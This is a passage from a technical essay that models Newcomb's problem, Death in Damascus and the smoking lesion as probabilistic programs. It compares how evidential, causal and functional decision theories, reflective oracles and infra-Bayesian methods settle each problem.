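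Di Lavore and Román's answer is therefore good advice for someone deciding in advance how she will behave, but an agent who follows EDT and can already see the money would normally choose differently. For example, Everitt and colleagues define two evidential rules for sequences of choices. Both condition on everything that has happened so far, so an agent following either rule would take both boxes.

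### Death in Damascus

Di Lavore and Román do condition on a policy in their program for another problem with a predictor. A merchant meets Death in Damascus, and Death promises to come for him the next day. The merchant can stay or flee to Aleppo. Escaping is worth 1,000 and the journey costs 1, but Death predicts perfectly where he will be. If these are his only options, he will meet Death either way, so EDT recommends staying, worth 0, over fleeing, worth −1.

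The second version, described earlier, has equal numbers of fleeing, staying and coin-tossing merchants. Death picks a city based on the merchant's type, and if the merchant is a coin-tosser, Death tosses his own coin.

For the coin-tosser there are four equally likely results:

| Merchant | Death | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | Aleppo | −1 |
| Aleppo | Damascus | 999 |
| Damascus | Aleppo | 1,000 |
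| Damascus | Damascus | 0 |

The average is 1,998 / 4, or 499.5. The paper and Di Lavore and Román's shorter version both give 445.5, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The paper's payoff table also seems to have two entries swapped, since it gives 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo and −1 for meeting him in Damascus, although only the journey to Aleppo should lower the payoff. This doesn't affect the average, but it would reverse the verdict in the version without a coin. The extended version by Di Lavore and colleagues, last revised in February 2026, has no section on decision problems, so it doesn't correct either mistake. The recommendation to toss the coin still holds despite both mistakes, since 499.5 is far above 0 and −1.

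Death's own coin doesn't affect the result. Coin-tossers would average (999 + 0) / 2 = 499.5 if he always waited for them in Damascus, and (−1 + 1,000) / 2 = 499.5 if he always waited in Aleppo.

The recommendation requires conditioning on the strategy. If the program conditioned instead on the city where the merchant ends up, tossing the coin would not be one of his options, and the runs ending in Damascus would include both merchants who always stay and merchants whose coin toss sent them there. Damascus would be worth 166.7 and Aleppo 165.7, so the merchant would stay in Damascus.

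Unlike the Newcomb program, this one can also express CDT, because Death acts on the merchant's type before the merchant moves. If the strategy is set from outside while Death still responds to the type the program drew, staying is worth 500, fleeing 499 and the coin 499.5. CDT therefore recommends staying, though this depends on the equal shares of the three types, which make Death equally likely to be in either city. If the chance that he is in Damascus is d, staying is worth 1000 × (1 − d) and fleeing 1000 × d − 1, so fleeing is better once d exceeds 0.5005. A merchant who follows CDT and concludes that he will stay has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, which makes fleeing look better. Once he decides to flee, he has reason to think that Death will be in the other city, which makes staying look better. The coin doesn't solve this problem, because its causal value is the average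 of the other two and so can never be higher than both.

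## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program

The programs in the last section leave out how the predictor does its job. One conditions on the prediction being right, and the other gives the predictor an imperfect reading of the agent's disposition. A predictor could instead have a copy of the agent's program and run it before filling the box. Nested inference can express this directly, because the agent is a function that any other part of the program can call. With 1,000 in the opaque box, 1 in the transparent box and the same `payoff` function as before, the program reads:

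```
var predictor = function() {
  return sample(agent())
}

var agent = function() {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
    var prediction = predictor()
    factor(alpha * payoff(action, prediction))
    return action
  })
}
```

The agent samples a candidate action, simulates the predictor, and gives more weight to runs with higher payoffs. The predictor runs the agent's program and predicts the action it returns.

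### The regress and three ways to stop it

This program never returns, because `agent()` needs a prediction and so calls `predictor()`, which calls `agent()` again, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe the same loop for two players who each run the other's source code. They add that a device for telling whether ordinary programs halt would not help, because in general it could not predict a program that uses the same device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also starts from this regress.

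One remedy is a depth bound, a counter that drops by one with each simulation. When it reaches zero, the predictor guesses:

```
var predictor = function(depth) {
  return depth === 0 ? uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
                     : sample(agent(depth - 1))
}
```

The agent now takes `depth` as an argument and passes it to the predictor.

Another is random stopping. Before each simulation the predictor tosses a biased coin, and on heads it guesses instead of running the agent. This works only with sampling, because enumeration follows both results of every toss and never finishes. Even a sampler can fail to finish, because rejection sampling may need several attempts before it accepts an action, and each attempt may start another simulation. At α = 1, the simulations are certain to end only if the predictor guesses at least 70% of the time. If it guesses half the time, a call to the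 agent has a 42% chance of finishing.

The third remedy is to solve for a fixed point. Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box. A predictor that runs the agent's program also predicts one box with probability q. The programmer writes the agent's choice as a function of q and looks for a value of q that the function returns unchanged.

For Newcomb's problem, all three remedies give the same answer. The following calculation is original, but it only adds up the four runs. If the predictor forecasts one box with probability q, the weights of the two actions are

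one box: ½ × (q × exp(1000α) + (1 − q))

both boxes: ½ × (q × exp(1001α) + (1 − q) × exp(α)).

The second is exp(α) times the first, whatever q is. The agent therefore prefers both boxes by odds of e^α to 1, which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. A softmax planner that weights actions by expected utility gives the same odds, because taking both boxes always raises the expected payoff by exactly 1. The depth bound changes the predictor's forecasts, but not the agent's choice:

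| α | Depth | Predictor forecasts one box | Agent takes both | Predictor is right | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 50% | 500.7 |
| 1 | 1 or more | 26.9% | 73.1% | 60.7% | 269.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 99.3% | 50% | 501.0 |
| 5 | 1 or more | 0.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 7.7 |

With a higher α, the agent more reliably chooses the action it rates best but earns much less. An agent with α = 0, which picks at random, would average 500.5 against the same kind of predictor.

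### Why running the same code is not enough

The predictor in this program runs the agent's exact code, and at α = 5 it is right 98.7% of the time. Even so, the agent's choice in this program is not evidence of the prediction.

One reason is that the code fixes only a distribution over actions. `agent(1)` returns the same distribution every time, but each `sample` from it is a fresh draw. The predictor does well at α = 5 because the agent nearly always takes both boxes, and it would do equally well by always forecasting two-boxing. When the agent does take one box, the predictor is wrong 99.3% of the time.

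The other reason would remain even if the agent had no randomness left. As α grows, the agent takes both boxes almost every time, and so does the simulated copy. But the variable `action` inside the agent's `Infer` is a candidate from the action prior, not the output of `agent`, so the simulated copy still returns `'both'` when the agent considers `'one'`. The comparison therefore includes a case in which the same program returns two different results on the same problem.

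Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT evaluates an impossible case. If two identical deterministic agents face the same choice, neither action causes the other, yet the actions cannot differ. CDT holds one action fixed while varying the other. The fresh-draw program does the same, although it wasn't written to follow CDT. Its `Infer` conditions on success, as EDT's calculation does, but arrives at CDT's answer because the draws are independent.

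### Drawing the choice once

To make the choice evidence of the prediction, the programmer can draw it once and use the stored value in both places. WebPPL, like Church, has a `mem` operator for this:

```
Infer(function() {
  var choose = mem(function(problem) {
    return uniformDraw(['one', 'both'])
  })
  var prediction = choose('newcomb')
  var action = choose('newcomb')
  factor(alpha * payoff(action, prediction))
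  return action
})
```

The first call to `choose('newcomb')` draws a choice and the second looks it up, so there are only two possible runs. In one, both calls return `'one'` and the weight is proportional to exp(1000α). In the other, both return `'both'` and the weight is proportional to exp(α). The odds in favour of one box are e^(999α) to 1, so even at α = 0.01 the agent takes both boxes only about once in 22,000 times. This also removes the regress, because the predictor looks up a choice instead of starting another inference.

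The shared draw affects the agent's choice only if it is in the agent's own model. Suppose the programmer runs the fresh-draw agent once at α = 1, stores its action, and uses the stored value both to fill the box and to play. This predictor is never wrong, but the agent still takes both boxes 73% of the time, because the program it reasons with contains separate draws. It wins 1 when it takes both boxes and 1,000 the other 27% of the time.

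WebPPL has a similar operator, `cache`, which stores results across all executions to avoid repeating deterministic computations, whereas `mem` stores them only for the current execution. Applying `cache` to `agent` would save time, because `agent` always returns the same distribution for a given depth, but it would not correlate two samples from that distribution. If `cache` were applied to the random choice, the first run would fix the choice for every later run, and `Infer` would never compare the two actions. According to WebPPL's documentation, using `cache` with a random function is unlikely to be appropriate.

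### Choosing an output or a policy

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a reason to draw the agent's choice once and reuse it at every call to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best consequences. Anything else that computes the function returns the same output, just as two working calculators both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. An agent considering taking one box should therefore suppose that the predictor's model of it also takes one box. When it compares outputs, the agent holds fixed anything that does not compute the function, such as a gene.

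Yudkowsky and Soares say that the dependence between agent and predictor weakens but does not disappear if the agent is not deterministic. In the fresh-draw program it does disappear, because the agent knows the exact probability with which it takes one box, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know this probability. Half of all agents take one box 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the predictor runs a separate simulation with fresh draws. An agent that takes one box is then 90% likely to be of the first type, so the probability that the prediction is one box is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. For an agent that takes both, it is 18%. The evidential values are 820 for one box and 181 for both, so one box is better even though the two simulations share no random values.

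*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of learning on this kind of dependence. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and are initially uncertain about how they themselves work. An agent's actions are therefore evidence about others with similar programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring simple universes always creates some dependence of this kind, because a universe with similar agents in it has a shorter description. Their agents reason according to EDT and would cooperate with an exact copy.

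An agent can also choose how often to take one box, instead of choosing a single action:

```
Infer(function() {
  var p = uniformDraw([0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1])
  var act = function() { return flip(p) ? 'one' : 'both' }
  var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
    return payoff(act(), act())
  }))
  factor(alpha * eu)
  return p
})
```

The first call to `act` is the agent's action and the second is the predictor's simulation. The two calls are independent draws for any given p. The expected payoff is 1000p from the opaque box plus 1 − p from the transparent one, or 1 + 999p, so the best policy is to always take one box. At α = 0.02 the agent picks p = 1 more than 99% of the time. Choosing a p that governs both the action and the simulation is therefore enough for one-boxing, even without a shared random draw.

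A follower of CDT can also accept this result. If p is set from outside before the predictor runs the program, p causes both the action and the prediction, and the values are still 1 + 999p. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would eagerly take a chance to commit itself to one box before the prediction. The disagreement is about whether an agent that never had that chance should still choose as though it were setting p.

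The inner `Infer` also matters here. If the programmer drops it and applies the factor to one simulated payoff, the most probable policy is p = 0.75 at α = 1 and p = 0.5 at α = 5. Only a mixed policy can win 1,001, which requires the simulation to take one box and the agent to take both, and weighting by outcome overvalues this chance result.

### A world program that contains the agent

In the programs above, the programmer decides which parts of the world depend on the choice. Nesov (2010) argues in *Controlling Constant Programs* that an agent should work this out for itself. He begins with Vladimir Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, a function `world()` with no arguments that calls `agent()` twice, once to fill the box and once to collect the winnings. Since `agent()` has no arguments either, the code already determines what `world()` returns, and the program contains no variable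 for the agent to set.

A commenter on the post asks why the agent shouldn't simply replace each call to itself with a candidate action, run the world and keep the best result. This is equivalent to the shared draw, and it works for `world()`. It fails for Nesov's `world2()`, where the predictor calls `agent2()`, a function that always gives the same output as `agent()` but has different code. Replacing only the calls to `agent()` leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes appears to yield more, by the amount in the transparent box.

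A program that uses `mem` has the same weakness. WebPPL's version reuses an earlier result only when the arguments match, so `choose('newcomb')` and `choose('Newcomb, 1960')` are separate draws even if the programmer thinks of them as the same problem.

Nesov's agent instead looks for proofs. If it can prove that `agent() == 1` implies `world2() == 1000000` and that `agent() == 2` implies `world2() == 1000`, it returns 1. The proofs can use the fact that `agent2()` always matches `agent()`, so it doesn't matter if their code differs. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent influences the world through every place where its decision makes a logical difference. He counts updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described, as an instance of it, though Dai left the work of inferring these consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". In UDT the agent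 chooses a policy covering every observation it might make, and doesn't revise the choice afterwards. Here the box is opaque, so the agent observes nothing before choosing, and UDT and FDT both recommend taking one box.

Relying on proofs can make the agent's comparison of actions worthless. If the agent returns 1, the statement `agent() == 2` is false, and a false statement implies anything. So if the agent could prove early on that it won't return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 would bring any sum. In the comments, Nesov mentions a rule that prevents this, by which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. The action prior serves a similar purpose in a probabilistic program.

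In this setting, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* divides the agent into modules, including a Simulator that tries to run a given function and a Correlator that searches for proofs that two functions return the same value. On that account, UDT differs from CDT because an agent with a Correlator can discover that `agent2()` will match its own choice. `Infer` has no Correlator. It can simulate `agent2()`, but equal distributions do not prove that two particular draws are equal.

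### Reflective oracles

A depth bound is harmless in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast never changes which action is better. In other problems, the agent's choice can depend on the bound. Suppose that Death, in the problem from the last section, predicts the merchant by running his program. A merchant with a high α who thinks that Death is guessing stays in Damascus to avoid the journey. A merchant one level deeper expects Death in Damascus and flees, and the next expects Death in Aleppo and stays. The choice keeps alternating with depth, so whether the merchant flees depends on whether the programmer chose an odd or an even bound.

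Fallenstein and colleagues look for an answer that doesn't depend on where the simulation stops. They give every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes. An oracle is called reflective if it meets these conditions for every program that is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1.

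The random answers avoid paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

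Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. The proof starts from a table giving the probability of a yes to each question. The table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are acceptable, so each table leads to a set of acceptable tables. Any probability of a yes is acceptable when the two probabilities a question compares are equal, so the acceptable answers have no gap where they switch from no to yes. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some table belongs to the set it leads to.

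They use the oracle to build an agent that follows CDT. Utilities run from 0 to 1. A test program simulates the world once with the action set to 1 and once with it set to 0, then returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the simulated results. The agent calls the oracle to check whether the test program returns 1 more than half the time, and takes action 1 if so. This picks the action with the higher expected utility. Because the agent makes only one call to the oracle, it always halts, and other programs can safely contain it.

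In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking both boxes and divide the payoffs by 1,001. Whatever the predictor does, taking both boxes raises the expected utility by 1/1,001, so the test program returns 1 with probability 0.5005 and a reflective oracle must answer yes. The agent therefore takes both boxes, a predictor that runs the agent's program forecasts this correctly every time, and the agent wins 1 before scaling. In Death's problem, the oracle's only consistent answer is random. The merchant stays with probability 0.5005, and Death's separate run of the same program sends Death to Damascus with the same probability, which makes staying and fleeing equally good.

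Each call to the oracle is a fresh draw, even for a repeated question, and the agent compares actions by setting them from outside. Both features favor two-boxing. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* removes the first by drawing a complete set of answers at once, so every program that asks the oracle a given question gets the same reply. Each reply must be the best one given that it was drawn. This still doesn't produce one-boxing if the predictor is a separate player who tries to match the agent. The agent considers departing from its drawn answer while the predictor's answer stays the same, and switching to two boxes then always gains 1. To avoid paradoxes, the construction forbids questions whose answer depends on that answer's own distribution, which excludes a predictor that reads the agent's answer directly.

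*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* changes the second feature. Its agent uses a conditional oracle to find which action has the higher probability of winning, conditional on taking it. This is the evidential comparison, made inside a world program that already contains the agent.

Consistency also leaves some of the oracle's answers undetermined. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 more than half the time, and returns 1 only if the answer is yes. The program can return 1 always, never or half the time without contradiction. Many reflective oracles are therefore possible, and *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* proposes a refinement to deal with this, in which each program has a utility function. A computer cannot run a reflective oracle as it could run the depth-bounded predictor. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*,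 reports that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values, with no guarantee of how soon. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a fully computable version that answers questions only about programs that finish quickly.

### The infra-Bayesian treatment

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, represents an agent's uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and evaluates each policy under the worst distribution in the set. Work from the past two years applies it to Newcomb's problem without simulation. The state of the world includes the policy that a perfect predictor expects, and the agent has no prior over what that policy is. If the agent acts against the expected policy, the run is contradictory and its probability becomes zero.

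Suppose that winning 1,000 counts as a loss of 0 and winning 1 as a loss of 1. If the agent takes one box, the state in which the predictor expected this gives a loss of 0, and the other state vanishes and also contributes 0, so the worst-case loss is 0. If the agent takes both boxes, the state in which the predictor expected one box vanishes, but the other gives a loss of 1, so the worst-case loss is 1. Taking one box is therefore better. Like the program that conditions on a correct prediction, this method removes the runs where the predictor is wrong, but it never renormalises what remains. It also needs no prior over predictions, because it takes the worst case.

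The main theorem concerns agents who face the same problem repeatedly. Here the best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss when outcomes may depend on the policy itself. If the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality, a far-sighted agent that is optimal in the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal in the problem. Pseudocausality fails if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise for an agent following the inferior policy.

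In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem under Drescher's rule, an agent whose policy is always to take both boxes never sees a full box. Its behaviour therefore looks the same as that of an agent who would take one box on seeing a full one and both on seeing an empty one. The two policies are equally good in the infra-Bayesian model, although the first wins 1 and the second wins 1,000. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the policies differ in practice, and the better one wins more over enough repetitions.

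The theorem is useful because it connects an abstract conclusion to something an agent could learn from experience. It will not persuade defenders of CDT, who reject its standard of success. By that standard, taking one box is best from the start, because outcomes are defined to depend on the policy.

### Whether the programmer decides the verdict

An obvious objection is that the agent's choice depends on one line of code. The agent takes both boxes if the program uses separate draws and one box if it uses a shared draw. If the programmer decides which to use, the program can't show which choice is rational.

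Part of the reply is that the draws describe the predictor, and a description can be wrong. The programs differ in how often the predictor is right about each kind of choice:

| Program | Right when the agent takes one box | Right when it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, α = 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| One shared draw | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown disposition, separate draws | 82% | 82% |

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. The separate-draw program meets that description at α of about 5.3, because nearly all its predictions are about agents who take both boxes. If the 99% must also hold for one-boxers, as their calculation of the expected winnings assumes, the separate-draw program is wrong, and someone could show this from records of past games. The programmer can't choose freely between the programs, because which one is right is a question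 of fact, like whether a parasite affects how people behave around kittens.

The physical details of the predictor can also settle whether it shares the agent's random draw. A program that appears to choose at random usually computes its choices from a starting number called a seed. A predictor that copies both the code and the seed gets the same result as the agent, while one that copies only the code gets a separate draw. According to a comment on Nesov's post, randomness in an agent would really be pseudorandomness. If so, a predictor with a complete copy of the agent always shares its draw.

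These replies do not cover every case. A deterministic agent makes the same choice every time, so there are no records of what the predictor does when the agent chooses otherwise. If the agent always takes both boxes and the predictor always expects it to, the records fit both programs. The programs differ only in what the prediction would have been if the agent had taken one box, which is also where CDT and FDT disagree. The shared draw does not force a causal agent to change its mind either. The agent can accept that the two values always match, set only the line for its own action from outside, and still find that taking both boxes is better by 1.

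Nesov would answer that the programmer shouldn't write the dependence, because the agent can derive it from the code of the world. This removes the choice from the description of the problem, but someone still has to choose the rules the agent uses to reason about actions it won't take. Given the same `world2()`, an agent that follows only causal links can return a different answer from one that also follows logical links.

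## The smoking lesion and other common-cause problems

The gene in the smoking lesion problem influences the agent's behaviour and, separately, her health, but unlike a predictor, it makes no forecast that could depend on her program. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to Brian Skyrms (1980), base their treatment of it on this difference. A follower of CDT would gladly commit to taking one box before the prediction, but she would refuse a contract that bound her not to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer had spread, because signing it would not lower her risk.

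The program for this problem is much like the one for the kitten example. Half of all people have the gene. Among people with the gene, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer; among those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 1,000.

```
var lesion = function(x) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var gene = flip(0.5)
    var smokes = flip(gene ? 0.8 : 0.2)
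    condition(smokes === x)
    var cancer = flip(gene ? 0.9 : 0.1)
    return (smokes ? 1 : 0) - (cancer ? 1000 : 0)
  }))
}
```

Among the runs with smoking, 80% have the gene, so a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A non-smoker's is 26%. To set the action from outside, the programmer changes `var smokes = flip(gene ? 0.8 : 0.2)` to `var smokes = x`. Conditioning on the action then excludes no runs, so the chance of cancer is 50% whether `x` is true or false.

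| Line that decides smoking | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flip(gene ? 0.8 : 0.2)` | −739 | −260 | Abstain |
| `x` | −499 | −500 | Smoke |

### An agent who knows what she likes

The program does not represent why people with the gene smoke more. In the usual story, the gene makes them like smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the agent cannot observe the lesion, but their lesion makes people love smoking, and a person can usually tell whether she loves smoking. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the reply from defenders of EDT that someone who feels a strong desire to smoke already has evidence of the gene, and that acting on the desire gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because it assumes that the gene causes a noticeable "tickle".

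To put the tickle into the program, suppose the gene affects only whether a person likes smoking. Of the people with the gene, 80% like smoking, compared with 20% of those without it. Smoking is worth 1 to those who like it and −1 to those who don't, and people mostly do what they like.

```
var lesionWithLiking = function(likes, x) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var gene = flip(0.5)
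    var liking = flip(gene ? 0.8 : 0.2)
    condition(liking === likes)
    var smokes = flip(liking ? 0.9 : 0.1)
    condition(smokes === x)
    var cancer = flip(gene ? 0.9 : 0.1)
    return (smokes ? (liking ? 1 : -1) : 0) - (cancer ? 1000 : 0)
  }))
}
```

| What she knows about herself | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes smoking | −739 | −740 | Smoke |
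| She dislikes smoking | −261 | −260 | Abstain |

This calculation is evidential, since it conditions on the action, yet it agrees with CDT. Replacing the 0.9 and 0.1 in the line for `smokes` with any other numbers strictly between 0 and 1 would leave the four values unchanged, because that line depends only on the liking, which the program has already fixed. If everyone acted on her liking, the first program's comparison of −739 with −260 would compare a person who likes smoking with one who doesn't, and abstaining would not turn the first person into the second.

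The defence works only if all or nearly all of the gene's influence on smoking comes through the liking. The gene raises the chance of cancer by 80 percentage points, which lowers expected utility by 800, while smoking adds 1. The evidential agent therefore abstains whenever smoking would raise her probability of having the gene by more than 1/800, or 0.125 percentage points. Suppose that among people who like smoking, those with the gene smoke 91% of the time and those without it 90%, perhaps because the gene also makes its carriers slightly impulsive. Smoking then has an expected utility of −740 and abstaining −726, so she abstains. Even a gap of about 0.07 percentage points above the 90% rate would be enough to change her choice.

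The agent can tolerate a larger difference in her chance of cancer when the stakes are lower. In the chapter's version, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, so she can tolerate a difference of up to ten percentage points. With the numbers used here, she can tolerate at most a tenth of a point.

### Metatickles and deliberation

A gene might work through something other than a liking. It could make people underrate the harm in smoking, for example, and then the evidence would lie in a belief. Ellery Eells covered such cases in the early 1980s with the idea of a metatickle, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Eells assumes that a common cause leads a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best. He also assumes that the agent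 believes this, and that she knows what her beliefs and desires are. The cause then has no route to her choice that she doesn't already know about. If T is the metatickle,

P(gene | act, T) = P(gene | T),

and the evidential and causal values of each act agree.

Richard Jeffrey gave a version that does not mention a common cause. He wrote that the beliefs and desires that matter are those an agent has at the end of deliberation, because she acts on those. Once she knows them, performing the act gives her no further news.

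Huttegger thinks both versions say too little about how deliberation reaches that end. While the agent deliberates, her probability of smoking is itself evidence about the gene. This evidence can change how she evaluates the acts, which changes her probability of smoking again. Skyrms modelled this loop and found that it need not end where Eells and Jeffrey expected. He and Huttegger work with Newcomb's problem, but the lesion problem has the same structure, so the argument carries over with the numbers above.

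Let p be the agent's current probability that she will smoke. Under Skyrms's law of motion, p rises when smoking has the higher evidential value and falls when abstaining does. Let the gap be P(gene | smoke) − P(gene | abstain). Following Eells, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, since an agent who is certain what she will do has finished learning about herself. For illustration, suppose the gap is 2.4p(1 − p), which equals 0.6 when p is one half, the same as in the population.

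Smoking has the higher value only while the gap is below 1/800, which happens when p is below 0.052% or above 99.948%. An agent who starts between these two points finds abstaining better, so p falls. When it drops below 0.052%, smoking becomes better and p rises again. She settles at 0.052%, where the two acts have equal value. Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out more than 99.948% sure that she will smoke ends up smoking for certain. According to CDT, abstaining is wrong, but the agent who settles at 0.052% ends her deliberation with both acts permissible and with the gene and the act still correlated.

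Eells answered with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's beliefs or desires, so Eells's model amounts to a new decision theory rather than a defence of the old one. In Skyrms's model, the gap between the two conditional probabilities depends only on p, so it stops shrinking when p stops moving. Huttegger instead treats the two probabilities as separate quantities that keep moving towards each other for as long as they differ. At the point where Skyrms's agent gets stuck, the gap therefore keeps closing, smoking becomes the more attractive option, and p begins to rise. In Newcomb's problem, the same approach leads the agent to become certain of taking both boxes from almost any starting point, provided the dynamics are smooth and nothing else influences deliberation.

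His change is plausible. An agent who finds two acts equally good, but still thinks that choosing one would be evidence about her genes, has a reason to keep thinking. But the result concerns where deliberation ends, and getting there can take a very long time. Suppose that the gap starts at 0.6 and halves at regular intervals, and that the log odds of smoking change in proportion to the difference in value between smoking and abstaining. An agent who starts undecided becomes less likely to smoke for about nine half-lives, until the gap falls below 1/800. After that, smoking is better by at most 1, whereas abstaining was earlier better by hundreds, so she returns to 50% only after nearly 700 half-lives. These times don't depend on the constant of proportionality. An evidential agent with a deadline would therefore still abstain. Huttegger deliberately sets aside the time and effort of deliberation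 because he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories.

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge. But he replied that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, whose choices may have influences besides their beliefs and desires, or who "cannot quite tell" how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that any normative theory requires more than people can manage, and that CDT, for instance, requires beliefs about every relevant causal relationship.

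He concedes that the two theories can still disagree when the agent thinks that something hidden from her affects her choice, as the impulsive smoker above does. He says such an agent lacks integrity, meaning that she does not expect to act purely on her beliefs, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. A follower of CDT can also lack integrity. She makes the choice her theory endorses but believes that other things also determined it, so she may choose "correctly for the wrong reasons".

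Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence produces a version of EDT that smokes, but note that this version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger counts this as a success because he wants EDT and CDT to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a flaw because an FDT agent smokes and still takes only one box.

### What the action prior should describe

In the smoking lesion problem, as in the kitten problem, the choice can depend on the action prior. An evidential agent smokes if its prior is uniform, because a uniform draw does not depend on the gene, but abstains if its prior uses the separate smoking rates of people with and without the gene. It also smokes if its prior is the population's overall smoking rate, which does not depend on the gene either.

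Di Lavore and Román model the problem with the same utilities. They draw the gene and the desire to smoke together, and they note that the problem implicitly assumes a correlation between the desire and smoking. Their model gives the usual verdicts, and they group the smoking lesion with the problems where CDT does better.

They wrote no program for the smoking lesion. A program that drew the action uniformly, as their Newcomb program does, would return smoking if no condition linked the action to the gene. Adding a soft condition that smoking and the gene agree with probability 0.8 would produce their verdict, not smoking. The expected utilities would then be −739 for smoking and −260 for not smoking. As in the Newcomb program, setting the action from outside would not change these values, so the program could not represent CDT's reasoning.

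Their remark that EDT needs careful modelling here seems right, because the result depends on whether the calculation conditions on the agent's desire. Their calculation conditions only on her action, as it did for the transparent boxes. It therefore averages over people with and without the desire, even if she observes her own, and abstaining comes out better. Conditioning on the desire as well makes smoking better for someone who has it.

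The population's rates are the right prior for an outsider who knows only that a person smokes. An agent who is deciding knows more, and the line that draws her action should describe how she acts given what she knows. One way to do this is to draw the action from her own policy, by running the agent's code with her liking for smoking as input. If she also conditions on her liking, the expected utilities are −739 for smoking and −740 for not smoking, so an agent who likes smoking will smoke.

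A critic of EDT would want an example of an agent who knows her own decision procedure and still chooses badly. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tries to construct one. A different example shows one thing that can go wrong. Everyone runs the same softmax planner with α = 1 and knows that everyone does. The planner's `factor` includes the agent's liking for smoking, which is 1 or −1, but the part of the program that estimates the chance of cancer has no access to that value.

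Suppose that everyone almost always abstains. Agents who like smoking and agents who don't estimate the same risk from it, so their preferences differ only by the liking, and those who like smoking are e², or about 7.4, times as likely to smoke. A person who smokes therefore likes it with probability 88% and has the gene with probability 73%. Her chance of cancer is 68%, compared with 50% for someone who abstains, and this apparent added risk lowers the expected utility of smoking by about 183. So both kinds of agent do almost always abstain, and even those who like smoking do it only about once in 10^79 occasions. Half of all agents still get cancer, and those who like smoking miss the pleasure without lowering their risk.

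In this example, the correlation that keeps everyone from smoking comes entirely from choices that practically nobody makes. It also depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose that agents smoke by accident 1% of the time, whether or not they like smoking, and otherwise take the best action. If everyone abstained apart from these accidents, smoking would not be evidence of the gene, and those who liked it would want to smoke. But once they smoked more often than the others, smoking would become evidence again. Those who like smoking end up doing it deliberately less than once in 10,000 occasions, just often enough to make the two acts equally good, and are stuck there like Skyrms's deliberator.

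| How the program treats the action | Smoking, for someone who likes it | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population's rates, by gene | −739 | −260 | Abstain |
| Uniform draw | −499 | −500 | Smoke |
| Own policy, liking known | −739 | −740 | Smoke |
| Own policy, liking hidden (α = 1) | −682 | −500 | Abstain |

It is debatable whether the agent with the hidden liking is a fair test of EDT. Huttegger quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how anyone acts on beliefs they can't introspect on, and the same could be said of desires. This objection is somewhat persuasive for people, but a program can easily pass a number to one function and not to another, so a modeller could build such an agent by accident.

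### Muggsy and the fallen door

Stern calls his version of the smoking lesion problem Big Tobacco's Dream. He proposes conditioning on an intervention instead of the act, which gives CDT's verdict in this case because, in a program, it amounts to sampling the action independently of the gene. He then uses causal graphs to search for other cases in which an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

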